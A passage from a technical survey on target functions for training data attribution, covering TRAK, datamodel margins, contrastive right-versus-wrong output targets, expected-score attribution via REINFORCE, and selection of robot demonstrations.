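5. Shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

Before the last two steps, the score of training example i for query z is

score(i) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

Here φ(z) and φᵢ are the shortened gradients of the log-odds for the query and the training example, and Φ stacks the φᵢ of all training examples.

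TRAK uses ΦᵀΦ as the curvature matrix and builds it from gradients of the output function, so the choice of output function affects the ranking even for a single query. Each training example has weight 1 in the matrix with log-odds gradients, but would have weight (1 − p)² with loss gradients, which is 0.0001 at p = 0.99. The full formula for logistic regression uses a weight of p(1 − p), or about 0.01 at the same p, but Park and colleagues left this weight out because it made little difference to their results.

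In the full formula, a confident example has a small gradient but also adds little curvature, and the two effects partly cancel. TRAK keeps the small gradient but not the small curvature, which could explain a problem with the last factor, 1 − pᵢ. Khaddaj and colleagues found that large logits often pushed this factor to zero, which also set those training examples' scores to zero. Dropping the factor didn't hurt the LDS and in many cases improved it. Yu and colleagues arrived at their log-odds gradients through a similar experiment with TRAK.

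Park and colleagues describe choosing an output function as linearising as much as possible, but not too much. One extreme is to linearise nothing and leave a single Newton step (a jump to the minimum of a quadratic approximation) to handle all the curvature in the network and the loss, as an ordinary influence function does. The other extreme is to linearise the loss, which is far from linear in the parameters. This also leaves no minimum to solve for. At the trained parameters, the gradients of the training examples sum to zero, so the linearised total loss is flat, and removing one example turns it into a slope with no lowest point. TRAK falls between these extremes because it treats the log-odds as linear in the parameters but keeps the exact function from log-odds to loss.

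On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.27 using 20 models, compared with 0.04 for an influence function using one. This gain isn't evidence for the log-odds as a target, because switching the influence function's query from loss to log-odds would only have flipped the sign of its scores. The gain must come from other parts of TRAK, such as its curvature matrix and averaging over models.

### How accurate TRAK's approximation is

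In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) work out the error that each step introduces. They treat the result of leave-one-out retraining as the true influence and compare two extreme cases, one where the test point is a copy of the training example and one where the two are unrelated.

The straight-line approximation in step 1 is poor, with an error that can be about as large as the influence being estimated. The formula for leaving out one example adds very little further error. But a copied example has so much more influence than an unrelated one that the difference is still clear despite the approximation. TRAK can therefore separate strong influences from weak ones without getting the exact order right.

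The random projection can destroy this gap between strong and weak influences. When it shortens gradients from d numbers to k, it multiplies the strong influences by about k/d and the weak ones by about √(k/d), so the strong ones shrink more. Tong and colleagues simulated this for a small three-class model with 200 parameters. They divided the 5th percentile of the strong influences by the 95th percentile of the weak ones. When this ratio is above 1, the two groups barely overlap.

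| Scores | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| After linearising | 1.49 |
| After the leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
| Projection to 75% of the parameters | 1.42 |
| Projection to 50% | 1.11 |
| Projection to 25% | 0.89 |
| Projection to 10% | 0.42 |

Projections in real applications reduce the number of dimensions much further. In one version of TRAK, for example, Yu and colleagues used 4,000 dimensions for about 130 million trainable parameters, or 0.003% of the parameter count. The main theorems don't cover such cases, because they assume fewer parameters than training examples. Park and colleagues found that the LDS rose with the number of dimensions only up to a point and then fell, which the theory doesn't predict. They suspect that a smaller projection also suppresses noise.

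The theory shows that TRAK can find the most influential examples even when the log-odds aren't close to linear in the parameters, but it doesn't compare targets either.

### Why datamodels use margins

Ilyas and colleagues fitted linear regressions, called datamodels, to retrained classifiers, and they could have used any target. A regression depends on the target's actual values, so loss and log-odds can give different datamodel scores even for a single query.

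They rejected plain correctness, which is 1 if the classifier gets the test image right and 0 if it doesn't. For more than 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images, correctness was the same for every classifier they trained, so the regression had no variation to explain. Correctness also discards information about the model's confidence.

To choose among the alternatives, they trained 200 classifiers on the same random subset of the data. For each test image, they checked whether the 200 values of a candidate target followed a normal distribution, as the textbook model of linear regression assumes. For correctness, the probability of the correct class and the loss, the values for almost every image failed the test. For the margin, the results looked as expected for normally distributed values.

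Ilyas and colleagues call this test a heuristic and say that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good fit, which seems right. The 200 classifiers all saw the same data, so the test measures the noise between training runs and doesn't show how the target responds when the data changes. The test also didn't include the log-odds, so it can't show that the margin is a better target than the log-odds.

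The margin has a practical advantage because its sign shows whether the prediction is correct, so researchers can search for a set of training images whose removal should push it below zero. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or 0.4% of the training set, was enough to make the classifier wrong. Mislabeling 35 chosen images had the same effect.

### When effects add up

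A stronger argument for log-odds and margins is that the effects of training examples may be closer to additive on these scales. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a model whose probability of the correct answer depends on how many related examples it was trained on.

Suppose a test image has 20 related training images, and the log-odds of the correct class equal the number of these images in the training set minus 10. With all 20, the log-odds are 10 and the probability is 0.99995. Removing any one image lowers the probability by less than 0.0001, and the 20 separate effects add up to a predicted drop of 0.0016. But removing all 20 lowers the probability to 0.00005. The prediction for the loss is also far too small, because the separate effects again add up to 0.0016 while the loss increases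 by 10. On the log-odds scale, removing one image lowers the value by 1 and removing all 20 lowers it by 20, so adding the separate effects gives exactly the right total.

The example assumes that the log-odds are linear in the data, and the result follows from this assumption. It shows that a sum can fail badly for the probability and still work for the log-odds, but it doesn't show whether real networks behave this way.

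Saunshi and colleagues split the margin of a test image into a constant, the separate effects of the training examples, and interactions between examples. The best linear datamodel captures the first two parts but misses the interactions. If two overlapping random training sets tend to produce similar margins, the interactions must be small, so the researchers could estimate the linear datamodel's error without fitting one. For almost half of the 1,000 test images they studied, the interactions accounted for less than 10% of the margin's average squared value. The fit was worst for images near the decision boundary, where the margin is close to zero.

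However, this measure overstates how well the linear model fits, because the average squared value includes the constant. If an image has an average margin of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the interactions can't exceed 1% of the total, even if they cause all of the variation. That alone could make the fit look better for confident predictions than for borderline ones. A fairer test would measure the interactions as a share of the variation around the average.

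Taking log-odds fixes the flattening of probabilities near 0 and 1, but no change of scale can make effects add up if examples substitute for one another. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which the model succeeds if it has group 1 or 2, and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, each group gets a score of 1/4. Removing groups 1 and 2 makes the model fail, while removing groups 1 and 3 does no harm, yet the remaining scores sum to 1/2 in both cases. The paper points out that a model in which each group adds 1/4 has the same scores, so the scores don't distinguish the two models.

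### Why the LDS may not separate loss from log-odds

Comparing LDS values often can't show whether loss or log-odds is the better target. Suppose a researcher trains one model on each random subset and computes influence scores for one query from a single trained model. The loss falls whenever the log-odds rise, so ranking the retrained models by loss reverses their ranking by log-odds. The predicted ranking reverses too, because each loss score is −(1 − p) times the log-odds score. The LDS is the rank correlation between the actual and predicted rankings. Reversing both leaves it unchanged, so the two targets get the same LDS even if one has more additive effects.

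This also makes it matter less when a paper confuses loss with log-odds. Khaddaj and colleagues define the LDS in terms of the loss and say that earlier work found the loss to be roughly linear in the training data, although Ilyas and colleagues fitted margins. They then run TRAK with an output function printed as p/(1 − p), without the logarithm that their next formula needs. With one model per subset and matching signs, the LDS would be the same for loss and log-odds anyway.

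Averaging over several training runs breaks the equivalence. Suppose two models trained on subset 1 have log-odds of 0 and 6, and two models trained on subset 2 both have log-odds of 2.

| | Average log-odds | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Subset 1 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Subset 2 | 2 | 0.13 |

Subset 1 looks better than subset 2 by log-odds but worse by loss. The single bad run on subset 1 raises its average loss a lot, while the very good run can't lower it by much because the loss can't go below zero.

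Park and colleagues average the outputs of five models for each of 100 subsets, so the choice between loss and log-odds affects their LDS. *Daunce* (2025) similarly defines the quantity to predict as the expected output over the randomness of training. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) follows Ilyas and Engstrom in fixing all the randomness. With no noise to average away, loss and log-odds give the same LDS.

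With three or more classes, one model can have higher log-odds than another and still have a smaller margin, so log-odds and margin can order the retrained models differently even with one model per subset. Loss and log-odds rank single models the same way from best to worst, so a researcher comparing them with one model per subset has to look at the sizes of the predicted changes as well as their order, for example by measuring how far each prediction is from the change after retraining.

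## Contrasts between a right and a wrong output

A margin compares the correct class with its strongest rival. The same comparison works for whole texts, provided someone writes both of them down first. For a prompt x, a right output a and a wrong output b, the contrast target is

f = log p(a | x) − log p(b | x)

f is the logarithm of the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities. If a travel article makes the answers Prague and Warsaw both 20% more probable, f doesn't change. When each output is a single token, f is the difference between two logits, which is a margin with a fixed wrong answer.

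The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the influence formula splits in two:

score of z for f = (score of z for log p(a | x)) − (score of z for log p(b | x))

A positive score means that the training example z raises a relative to b, but z may not raise the probability of a. A score of +1 could come from effects of +3 on a and +2 on b, or of −2 on a and −3 on b.

### What cancels and what remains

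The sentences "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and "Most adults who left Victoria noticed herself" differ only in the last word. Every earlier word has the same log-probability in both, because the text before it is the same. These terms cancel in the contrast, so a training sentence that only makes "Victoria" more probable gets a score of zero. The prompt cancels for the same reason, so including it doesn't affect a contrast, though it can change the ranking under a loss target.

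When two outputs share words after the point where they differ, a training example's effects on those words cancel only partly. The word "cars" follows "few" in "There are few cars" and "all" in "There are all cars", so a training example may change its probability more in one sentence than in the other.

The earlier example of "George Washington." shows how much partial cancellation can achieve. A quiz sheet outranked a history book because it made the full stop more probable. Suppose the wrong output is "John Adams.", the quiz sheet has the same effect on its full stop, and the history book takes probability from all other first names in proportion:

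| Change in | History book | Quiz sheet |
|---|---|---|
| log p("George Washington.") | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| log p("John Adams.") | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contrast | +0.05 | 0 |

Now the history book ranks first, and nobody had to decide whether to leave the full stop out.

The contrast still includes any effect that favours one output over the other, even if the researcher didn't mean to measure it. For "The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself", a training sentence could score highly because its pronoun agrees with a male noun, or because it makes the model more likely to produce "himself" in any context. Averaging over pairs in which each pronoun is right equally often would largely remove the second effect.

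The result also depends on which wrong output the researcher picks. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, show this for the words of a prompt rather than for training examples. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary scores usually give the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains why a verb in "-ing" follows but not why that verb is "barking". In a contrast with "crying", the word that matters is "dog", and with "walking" it is "stop". Overall, on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which the two sentences differ in one point of grammar, contrastive scores were better than ordinary scores at picking out the word that the grammar depends on, and ordinary scores didn't always beat random ones.

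### Tracing errors in generated text

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) brought the contrast into training data attribution in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*. They wanted to find the faulty training examples that cause a model's mistakes, such as a summary that names the wrong country. The usual approach is to look for examples that make the faulty summary more probable. They objected that making an error less probable doesn't ensure that the model produces the right output instead. So they ranked training examples by how much they raise the probability of the error relative to that of a corrected version, which is the contrast above with its sign reversed.

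Ladhak and colleagues also explain why earlier work on classifiers paid little attention to contrasts. With two classes, raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. The contrast is then the log-odds, log p − log(1 − p), which ranks training examples exactly as the loss does for a single query. They extend this argument to classifiers with a few classes, which goes too far, because with three classes an example can already improve the loss while worsening the margin. The loss and the margin differ far more for a language model, where an example can make the right text more probable in many ways that don't change the probability of the wrong text.

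Their method, Contrastive Error Attribution, doesn't compute a gradient for each training example. It works as follows:

1. Collect a few errors and write a correction for each.
2. Train a copy of the model for a few steps on the corrections, and another copy for a few steps on the errors.
3. Score each training example by its loss under the first copy minus its loss under the second.
4. Train a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest-scoring ones, and use it to rank the whole training set.

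If an example has a high score in step 3, the erring model fits it better than the corrected model does. For small steps, this score is proportional to the contrast's influence score computed without the curvature matrix.

To test the method, Ladhak and colleagues planted errors in XSum, a set of about 204,000 news articles with one-sentence summaries. For example, they replaced "England" with "China" in half of the summaries where England appeared in both the article and the summary. They made four such swaps, each affecting 0.4% to 1.2% of the data. After training a summarisation model, they gave each method five faulty summaries per swap and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 means every planted error ranks above every clean example. Their method averaged 93, BM25 reached 13 and TracIn 3.

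The gap between 93 and 3 reflects three changes at once: the contrast, the use of loss differences instead of gradient products, and the classifier. The paper reports their separate effects only for the London-to-Belfast swap. The full method scored 96 there, and 86 without the classifier. It scored 18 without the contrast, apparently also without the classifier, so the contrast added almost 70 points. Adding the contrast and the classifier to TracIn raised its score from 2 to 87.

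This test suits a contrast unusually well because the error is a single name, and the correction restores the original name and changes nothing else. Without the contrast, a faulty summary about an England football game would match thousands of correct articles about football.

The researchers also tested their method on real errors. A model trained on *New York Times* summaries named a person missing from the article in 18.1% of its own summaries. They corrected 20 of these faulty summaries by hand, removed the 50,000 training examples that their method ranked highest, and retrained the model. The rate fell to 5.2%, compared with 17.9% after removing as many examples with TracIn. On a set of restaurant descriptions, the method needed only five corrected examples to reduce the rate of factual errors from 6.1% to 2.8%, while TracIn reduced it to 5.1%. Both comparisons show that the method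 works as a whole, but TracIn lacked all three of its changes, so they don't show how much the contrast contributes.

Contrastive Error Attribution did much worse in later tests on larger models. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, repeated the entity swaps with three chat models of about 7 billion parameters. They measured how often a planted error ranks above another example, where guessing gives 50%. Contrastive Error Attribution scored between 57% and 72%, below BM25 in all 12 comparisons, although it had scored at least 97% on this kind of measure in the original experiments. Their own method kept a contrast, but also subtracted each example's score in the model before fine-tuning and averaged over training epochs. It scored between 82% and 94%. Without the subtraction, its score on one model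 and swap fell from 93% to 68%.

A contrast alone wasn't enough because it can't cancel an association that already favoured one output before fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues also seem to use a looser contrast, between 50 test outputs with the error and 50 without it. If the two groups come from different articles, their topics won't cancel the way they do between an error and its correction.

### Grammar and facts in controlled training runs

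Sindlinger and colleagues compared the contrast with its two halves, and they checked first that the property in question came from the training sentences they were looking for. They studied four grammatical phenomena:

- Quantifiers after existential "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Wh-islands: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"
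- Negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".

For each phenomenon, they trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contain it. They repeated this at four corpus sizes, from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For facts, they removed sentences that name both entities, such as Paris and France, and sentences that name only one if that entity is fairly rare. They then kept the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

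For each of these queries, they ranked about 5 million training sentences by the contrast and measured the share of the top ten that contained the property, which they call precision at 10. They used three approximations of the influence function: GradSim, which has no curvature matrix; TrackStar; and K-FAC, which approximates the curvature layer by layer. The table gives results for the largest models, with the best of the three approximations in the last column.

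| | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Right only with full corpus | Right only with filtered corpus | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 | 86% |
| Polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 | 51% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 | 50% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 | 35% |
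| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 | 26% |

K-FAC worked best for all four grammatical phenomena, and TrackStar worked best for facts. With the same contrast, precision for wh-islands was 50% with K-FAC and 15% with TrackStar. Corpus size mattered less than the choice of approximation, except that precision for reflexives was clearly higher in the smaller models.

The main comparison used K-FAC to rank training sentences by how much they raise the probability of the right sentence, by how much they lower the probability of the wrong one, and by the contrast between the two. For reflexives and polarity items, the contrast found substantially more relevant sentences than either measure alone. For existential "there", wh-islands and facts, it gave about the same results as the right sentence alone. Lowering the wrong sentence was the weaker signal throughout. Sindlinger and colleagues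 attribute this to the number of possible wrong forms, since few sentences specifically oppose "herself" even when many containing "himself" support the right answer.

It makes sense that subtracting the wrong answer changes little for facts, because each fact in the benchmark has an average of about 32 candidate answers and no group of training sentences supports "Paris is in Germany". Most of the top ten sentences for facts named only one of the two entities (see the section on prediction loss). Others expressed the relation with a different answer, such as "capital of" with Germany (4–9%), or with no relevant entity (2–13%). A contrast between France and Germany may not remove sentences of this last kind, because they can make a country's name depend more strongly on the capital in the query.

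The low precision for facts may also have a cause unrelated to the target. The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts after filtering but gained 158, even though the researchers had removed sentences only for facts that the full model already knew. They explain such gains by the removal of competing answers. For example, Prague became the top answer once the sentences about Warsaw were gone. But they trained each model only once, with the data in a different order, so the two models would differ on some facts even without filtering. Those differences should produce about as many gains as losses. If they explain the gains, more than half of the 261 losses might also have little to do with the missing sentences. In the table, precision tends to be higher where gains are rare, although six rows are too few to establish much.

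Precision at 10 also measures whether a sentence contains the property, not whether it influenced the model. BM25 scored 100% for reflexives, far above any influence method. The researchers counted a sentence as relevant if it contained a reflexive pronoun. Subtracting BM25's score for "The boy hurt herself" from its score for "The boy hurt himself" leaves only "himself" to search for, so every hit counts as relevant.

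For facts, the same subtraction hurts BM25. Contrasting "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" cancels the shared word "Paris", so sentences that mention only France score about as well as sentences that mention both Paris and France. An influence score still reflects "Paris", because the gradient for "France" depends on the words before it.

### Removing what the contrast finds

Dai and colleagues tested a contrast by retraining. The smooth function they differentiated, which they call the logistic margin loss, averages −log σ(m) over many sentence pairs, and m is the contrast between the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentence. Substituting the two probabilities gives

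σ(m) = p(grammatical) / (p(grammatical) + p(ungrammatical))

The logistic margin loss is therefore the loss of a classifier choosing between the two sentences. For a single pair, it gives the same ranking of training sentences as the plain contrast, apart from the sign. Over many pairs, it gives more weight to those with a small or negative margin, which shifts the ranking towards training sentences that affect those pairs.

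The retraining experiment described in the first section removed 60,000 influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon. It covered 15 phenomena and five 67-million-parameter models with different random starting points. In all 75 cases, accuracy fell further than after random removal. As a second control, the experiment removed the sentences with the highest BM25 scores. The table shows accuracy on new pairs for six of the phenomena.

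| Phenomenon | Random sentences removed | BM25 sentences removed | Influential sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 96.8% | 96.7% | 92.4% |
| "this store", not "this stores" | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Superlatives: "more than 5 forks" | 72.5% | 74.3% | 40.1% |
| Reflexives after a relative clause | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |
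| "Should I ever join?" | 33.0% | 22.8% | 3.7% |

The effects were also specific. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points compared with the original model, but on the others by a median of only 0.3. The exceptions were mostly closely related phenomena. For example, the sets for "this store" and "this grey store" shared 38% of their sentences, and removing either set lowered accuracy on the other phenomenon by about 8 points. We would expect this pattern if the contrast cancels whatever helps the model with English in general.

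Some of the largest drops are harder to interpret. A model that has lost a rule should pick the right sentence about half the time, but for five phenomena accuracy ended up below 50%, and in two cases below 10%, which means the retrained models usually chose the ungrammatical sentence. The contrast gives a high score to any training sentence that makes the right form more likely relative to the wrong one, including sentences that only make its word order or vocabulary more common. Removing 60,000 of these sentences can make the model prefer the wrong form. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for phenomena the models had barely learned, removal may only shift preferences tied to the templates of the test sentences.

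Dai and colleagues' retraining validates the contrast as a target, but it doesn't show that the contrast works better than plain loss, because they didn't repeat the removal with sentences ranked by the loss on the grammatical sentence alone. The results of Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the contrast would matter for some phenomena and not for others, but no one has compared the two rankings by retraining in this setting.

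The experiment affects how to read a low precision at 10. Sentences containing the phenomenon made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences of any kind, and less than 7% for most phenomena. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples in the corpus, removing 60,000 of them at random lowered accuracy less than removing the influential indirect ones. With superlatives, accuracy was 71% after the random removal of direct examples and 40% after the removal of influential indirect ones. Counting only direct examples as hits would therefore treat the more important sentences as misses.

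### One wrong output among many

A contrast compares two outputs and does not measure the probability of any other output. Suppose some training data lowers the probability of the right answer from 40% to 20%, lowers the wrong answer used in the contrast from 20% to 5%, and raises a different wrong answer from 40% to 75%. The ratio of the right answer to the contrasted wrong answer doubles from 2 to 4, so the data scores as helpful even though the model now gives the right answer half as often.

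Training can widen the margin between two responses while making the preferred one less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, increases the difference between their log-probabilities. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a small model to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They trace the effect partly to similarity between the two responses, since the preferred one tends to lose more probability when they are more alike. This complicates attribution, because the two outputs also need to be similar for their shared content to cancel. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of preferred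 and rejected responses both fall on test prompts too, so the effect isn't limited to the pairs used in training.

The simplest precaution is to report the two component scores along with their difference. An example that raises the right output and lowers the wrong one is a different finding from an example that lowers both. Another option is to list several wrong outputs b₁, b₂ and so on, and use

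f = log p(a | x) − log Σⱼ p(bⱼ | x)

For a multiple-choice question, the list of wrong outputs can include every wrong option. If it includes every possible text other than the right output a, the target becomes the log-odds of a. This contrast cancels less of a document's effect on the topic as a whole, because a document that makes the whole topic more probable raises the probability of a relative to all the texts on other subjects.

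### Finding a right output to compare with

A wrong country in a summary has an obvious correction, but a whole summary can be written correctly in many ways, as can many other outputs. Ladhak and colleagues therefore define the right output as the valid one closest to the model's own, which a person obtains by correcting only the error. A new summary by a journalist would be just as correct, but it would also differ in length, style and emphasis, and the target would include those differences.

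Even a small edit can correct two mistakes at once. In one of the restaurant examples, the model placed a coffee shop in the city centre instead of by the river and also left out that it was English. The correction fixes both, so a high-scoring training example could be responsible for the wrong location, the omission, or some of each. Two corrections that each fix one mistake would separate these effects.

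The contrast also requires someone to know that the output is wrong, and a person investigating an unfamiliar answer may not. Sindlinger and colleagues tested the right sentence alone partly for this reason. It was good enough for three of their five kinds of query, though they could tell this only because they had the wrong sentences for comparison.

### Normalising before subtracting

The score for a contrast equals the difference between two scores only if both are on the same scale. Sindlinger and colleagues scale every gradient to unit length, including those of the right and wrong sentences, and then subtract. This divides the two sentences' gradients by different numbers, so content that the sentences share may no longer cancel.

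A simplified example leaves out the curvature matrix and uses two directions in parameter space, one for the topic and one for the grammar. In it, a training example moves the model 4 units along the topic direction and 1 unit along the grammar direction.

| | Topic | Grammar | Score of the training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the right sentence | 4 | 3 | 19 |
| Gradient for the wrong sentence | 4 | 0 | 16 |
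| Difference | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Right sentence, unit length | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Wrong sentence, unit length | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Difference after scaling | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The topic cancels in the true contrast, and the example helps. After scaling, the topic no longer cancels and lowers the example's score enough to make it appear harmful. Scaling the training gradient too, as Sindlinger and colleagues do, would shrink this score but couldn't change its sign.

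The problem disappears if the two gradients have the same length, and it is small if the lengths are close. Dai and colleagues avoid it by taking the gradient of the whole objective first and scaling only the training sentence's gradient. The scaling changes the order of the training sentences but not the sign of any score. Because the procedures differ, the two sets of results are harder to compare, and it is unclear whether the contrast would have helped Sindlinger and colleagues more or less if they had subtracted first.

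### Outputs of different lengths

Each additional token usually lowers a text's probability, so a contrast between summed log-probabilities favours the shorter output. Averaging over tokens is the obvious remedy. It doesn't change the ranking of training examples for a single output, but it can for a contrast, because it divides the two outputs' scores by different numbers. If the right output has two tokens and the wrong one has one, a training example that scores +3 on the right output and +2 on the wrong one changes from helpful (3 − 2 = +1) to harmful (1.5 − 2 = −0.5).

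Averaging also introduces a bias that depends on how the tokenizer splits words. In the tokenizer that Sindlinger and colleagues use, "himself" is two tokens and the other reflexives are one. When they judged the models by average instead of summed log-probability, the number of reflexive queries that only the full model got right fell from 354 to 222, and precision at 10 with K-FAC rose from 30% to 46%. For polarity items, the number of queries fell from 33 to 8, and precision fell from 51% to 28%. The influence scores can't have changed, because dividing a gradient by the number of tokens has no effect once it is scaled to unit length, so the whole difference came from which queries counted as learned. Using a wrong output with as many tokens as the right one avoids the choice between summing and averaging, but this isn't possible for a pair like "himself" and "herself" with this tokenizer.

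## Task scores as targets

All the targets so far use the probabilities of texts written beforehand. But people often care about a score for what the model produces, such as accuracy on a test, exact match (whether the output is identical to a reference answer), a grader's mark, or the share of attempts in which a robot completes its task.

These scores can't go directly into the influence formula. If the model always outputs its most probable answer, the score has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, like the grammar accuracy in the first section. The scoring may also have no formula to differentiate, as when it depends on a human grader's judgement or on whether a ball slips out of a gripper.

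Researchers have three ways round this:

- Retrain the model on many subsets of the data and measure the score each time, as datamodels do.
- Differentiate a smooth proxy, such as the loss on correct answers.
- Let the model sample its outputs and differentiate the *expected score*, the average score over everything it might output.

*DataMIL* (2025), which selects training data for robots, compares two targets on four simulated tasks. It fits one datamodel to the robot's actual success and another to a proxy metric that needs no robot runs. Robots trained on the top 10% of the data ranked by the proxy datamodel succeeded only slightly less often than those trained on the top 10% ranked by the other.

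### The gradient of an expected score

Let R(y) be the score of output y for a prompt x. The expected score is

J = Σ_y p(y | x) R(y)

A given output gets the same mark whichever model wrote it, so R(y) doesn't depend on the parameters and needs no gradient. Only the probabilities change:

∇J = Σ_y R(y) ∇p(y | x)

This sum runs over every possible text. But ∇p = p ∇log p, which turns the sum into an average over outputs that the model samples itself:

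∇J = E[R(y) ∇log p(y | x)]

We can also subtract a constant b, called a baseline, from every score. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero and the baseline drops out of the average:

∇J = E[(R(y) − b) ∇log p(y | x)]

Reinforcement learning uses this formula, known as REINFORCE, to train models. Because the influence formula is linear in the target, it carries over to attribution:

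score of z for J = E[(R(y) − b) × (score of z for log p(y | x))]

The influence of a training example on the expected score is a weighted sum of its influences on the sampled outputs. For a one-token answer that is either right or wrong, this gives the weight p(1 − p) from the section on log-odds.

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of the Czech Republic and sample three answers. A grader gives "Prague" a score of 1, "Prague, on the Danube" 0.5 because the city is on the Vltava, and "Warsaw" 0. We subtract the average score of 0.5 as a baseline, which gives weights of +0.5, 0 and −0.5. The table uses made-up influences for two training documents.

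| | Weight | Geography quiz | Travel article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log p("Prague") | +0.5 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Change in log p("Prague, on the Danube") | 0 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Change in log p("Warsaw") | −0.5 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Score with the baseline | | +0.01 | 0 |
| Score without the baseline | | +0.015 | +0.015 |

The travel article makes all three answers more probable by the same proportion, so with the baseline it scores zero. Without the baseline, it ties with the quiz. In a very large sample the baseline would make no difference, because the sample would also contain the answers that the article makes less probable. In a small sample, it removes much of the noise. (Taking the baseline from the same three answers makes the scores a third too small on average, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

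Some noise remains even with a baseline, and halving it takes four times as many samples. The problem is worst for rare outcomes. If a model does something once in 1,000 outputs, 100 samples will miss it about 90% of the time. Every sample then gets the same task score, so every weight is zero and the attribution scores contain no information.

For language models, *Bergson* describes a practical version of this method. The researcher samples several outputs, has another language model grade them, and uses the grades as rewards in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning loss that compares each output's reward with those of the other outputs for the same prompt.

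### Tracing a robot's success to its demonstrations

Researchers often train robots by imitation. A person demonstrates a task many times, and a network, called the policy, learns to predict the person's actions from camera images and other sensor readings. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses the expected score to find which demonstrations help the robot succeed.

They let the trained robot attempt the task and give each attempt, or rollout, a return R of +1 for success and −1 for failure. A rollout τ consists of situations s₀, s₁, … and actions a₀, a₁, …, and its log-probability is

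log p(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here π is the policy and P describes how the world responds to an action. Only the middle term depends on the policy's parameters, so the others vanish from the gradient, which can be computed without a model of the physics. A demonstration scores highly if it made the actions in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed rollouts less likely.

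The method needs few rollouts because choosing data requires only a rough ranking. In simulation, the choice of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 rollouts for two simpler tasks and 50 to 100 for a harder two-armed task. On the harder task, Agia and colleagues combined their scores with a measure of demonstration quality. Their policy, trained on less than a third of the 300 demonstrations, then outperformed the standard policy trained on all of them. For the easiest task, 15% of the data was enough, but for the remaining task, removing almost any demonstration hurt performance.

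They also tested physical robots, using 25 rollouts per policy. In one task, a robot had to take a book from a shelf, sometimes with another book lying on top. Most demonstrations with a white background had no second book and showed the person pulling the target book out horizontally. The robot learned to do this whenever the background was white, even if the other book then fell. Removing the demonstrations with the lowest scores raised its success rate from 44% to 84%.

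In another task, the robot had to tuck a box under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the box and the rest picked it up first. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the box so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the box and failed, but policies trained on the chosen demonstrations succeeded 84% to 88% of the time.

The derivation doesn't explain the impressive box result. When every rollout has a return of −1, a baseline of −1 makes all the weights zero. Without a baseline, the log-probability gradients still average to zero, apart from noise. The useful ranking probably came from the stand-in that Agia and colleagues differentiate in place of the log-probability, because its gradient need not average to zero. The scores would then penalise demonstrations whose gradients resemble those of the failed attempts, which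 in this case involved sliding. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), Agia presents the method as a way to diagnose failures after deployment, where sets of rollouts that all fail may be common.

*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a robot model with billions of parameters and 50 simulated tasks. On six physical tasks, the model succeeded in 68.0% of attempts after training on a selected two thirds of the demonstrations, compared with 60.0% after training on all of them. This difference, 102 successes against 90 in 150 attempts each, could easily be due to chance. The advantage over other ways of selecting the same amount of data is clearer, since random selection gave 50.0% and selection by expert judgements of quality gave 47.3%. The demonstrations that people consider best are therefore not always the ones that help the robot most.

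### Imitation loss and robot success

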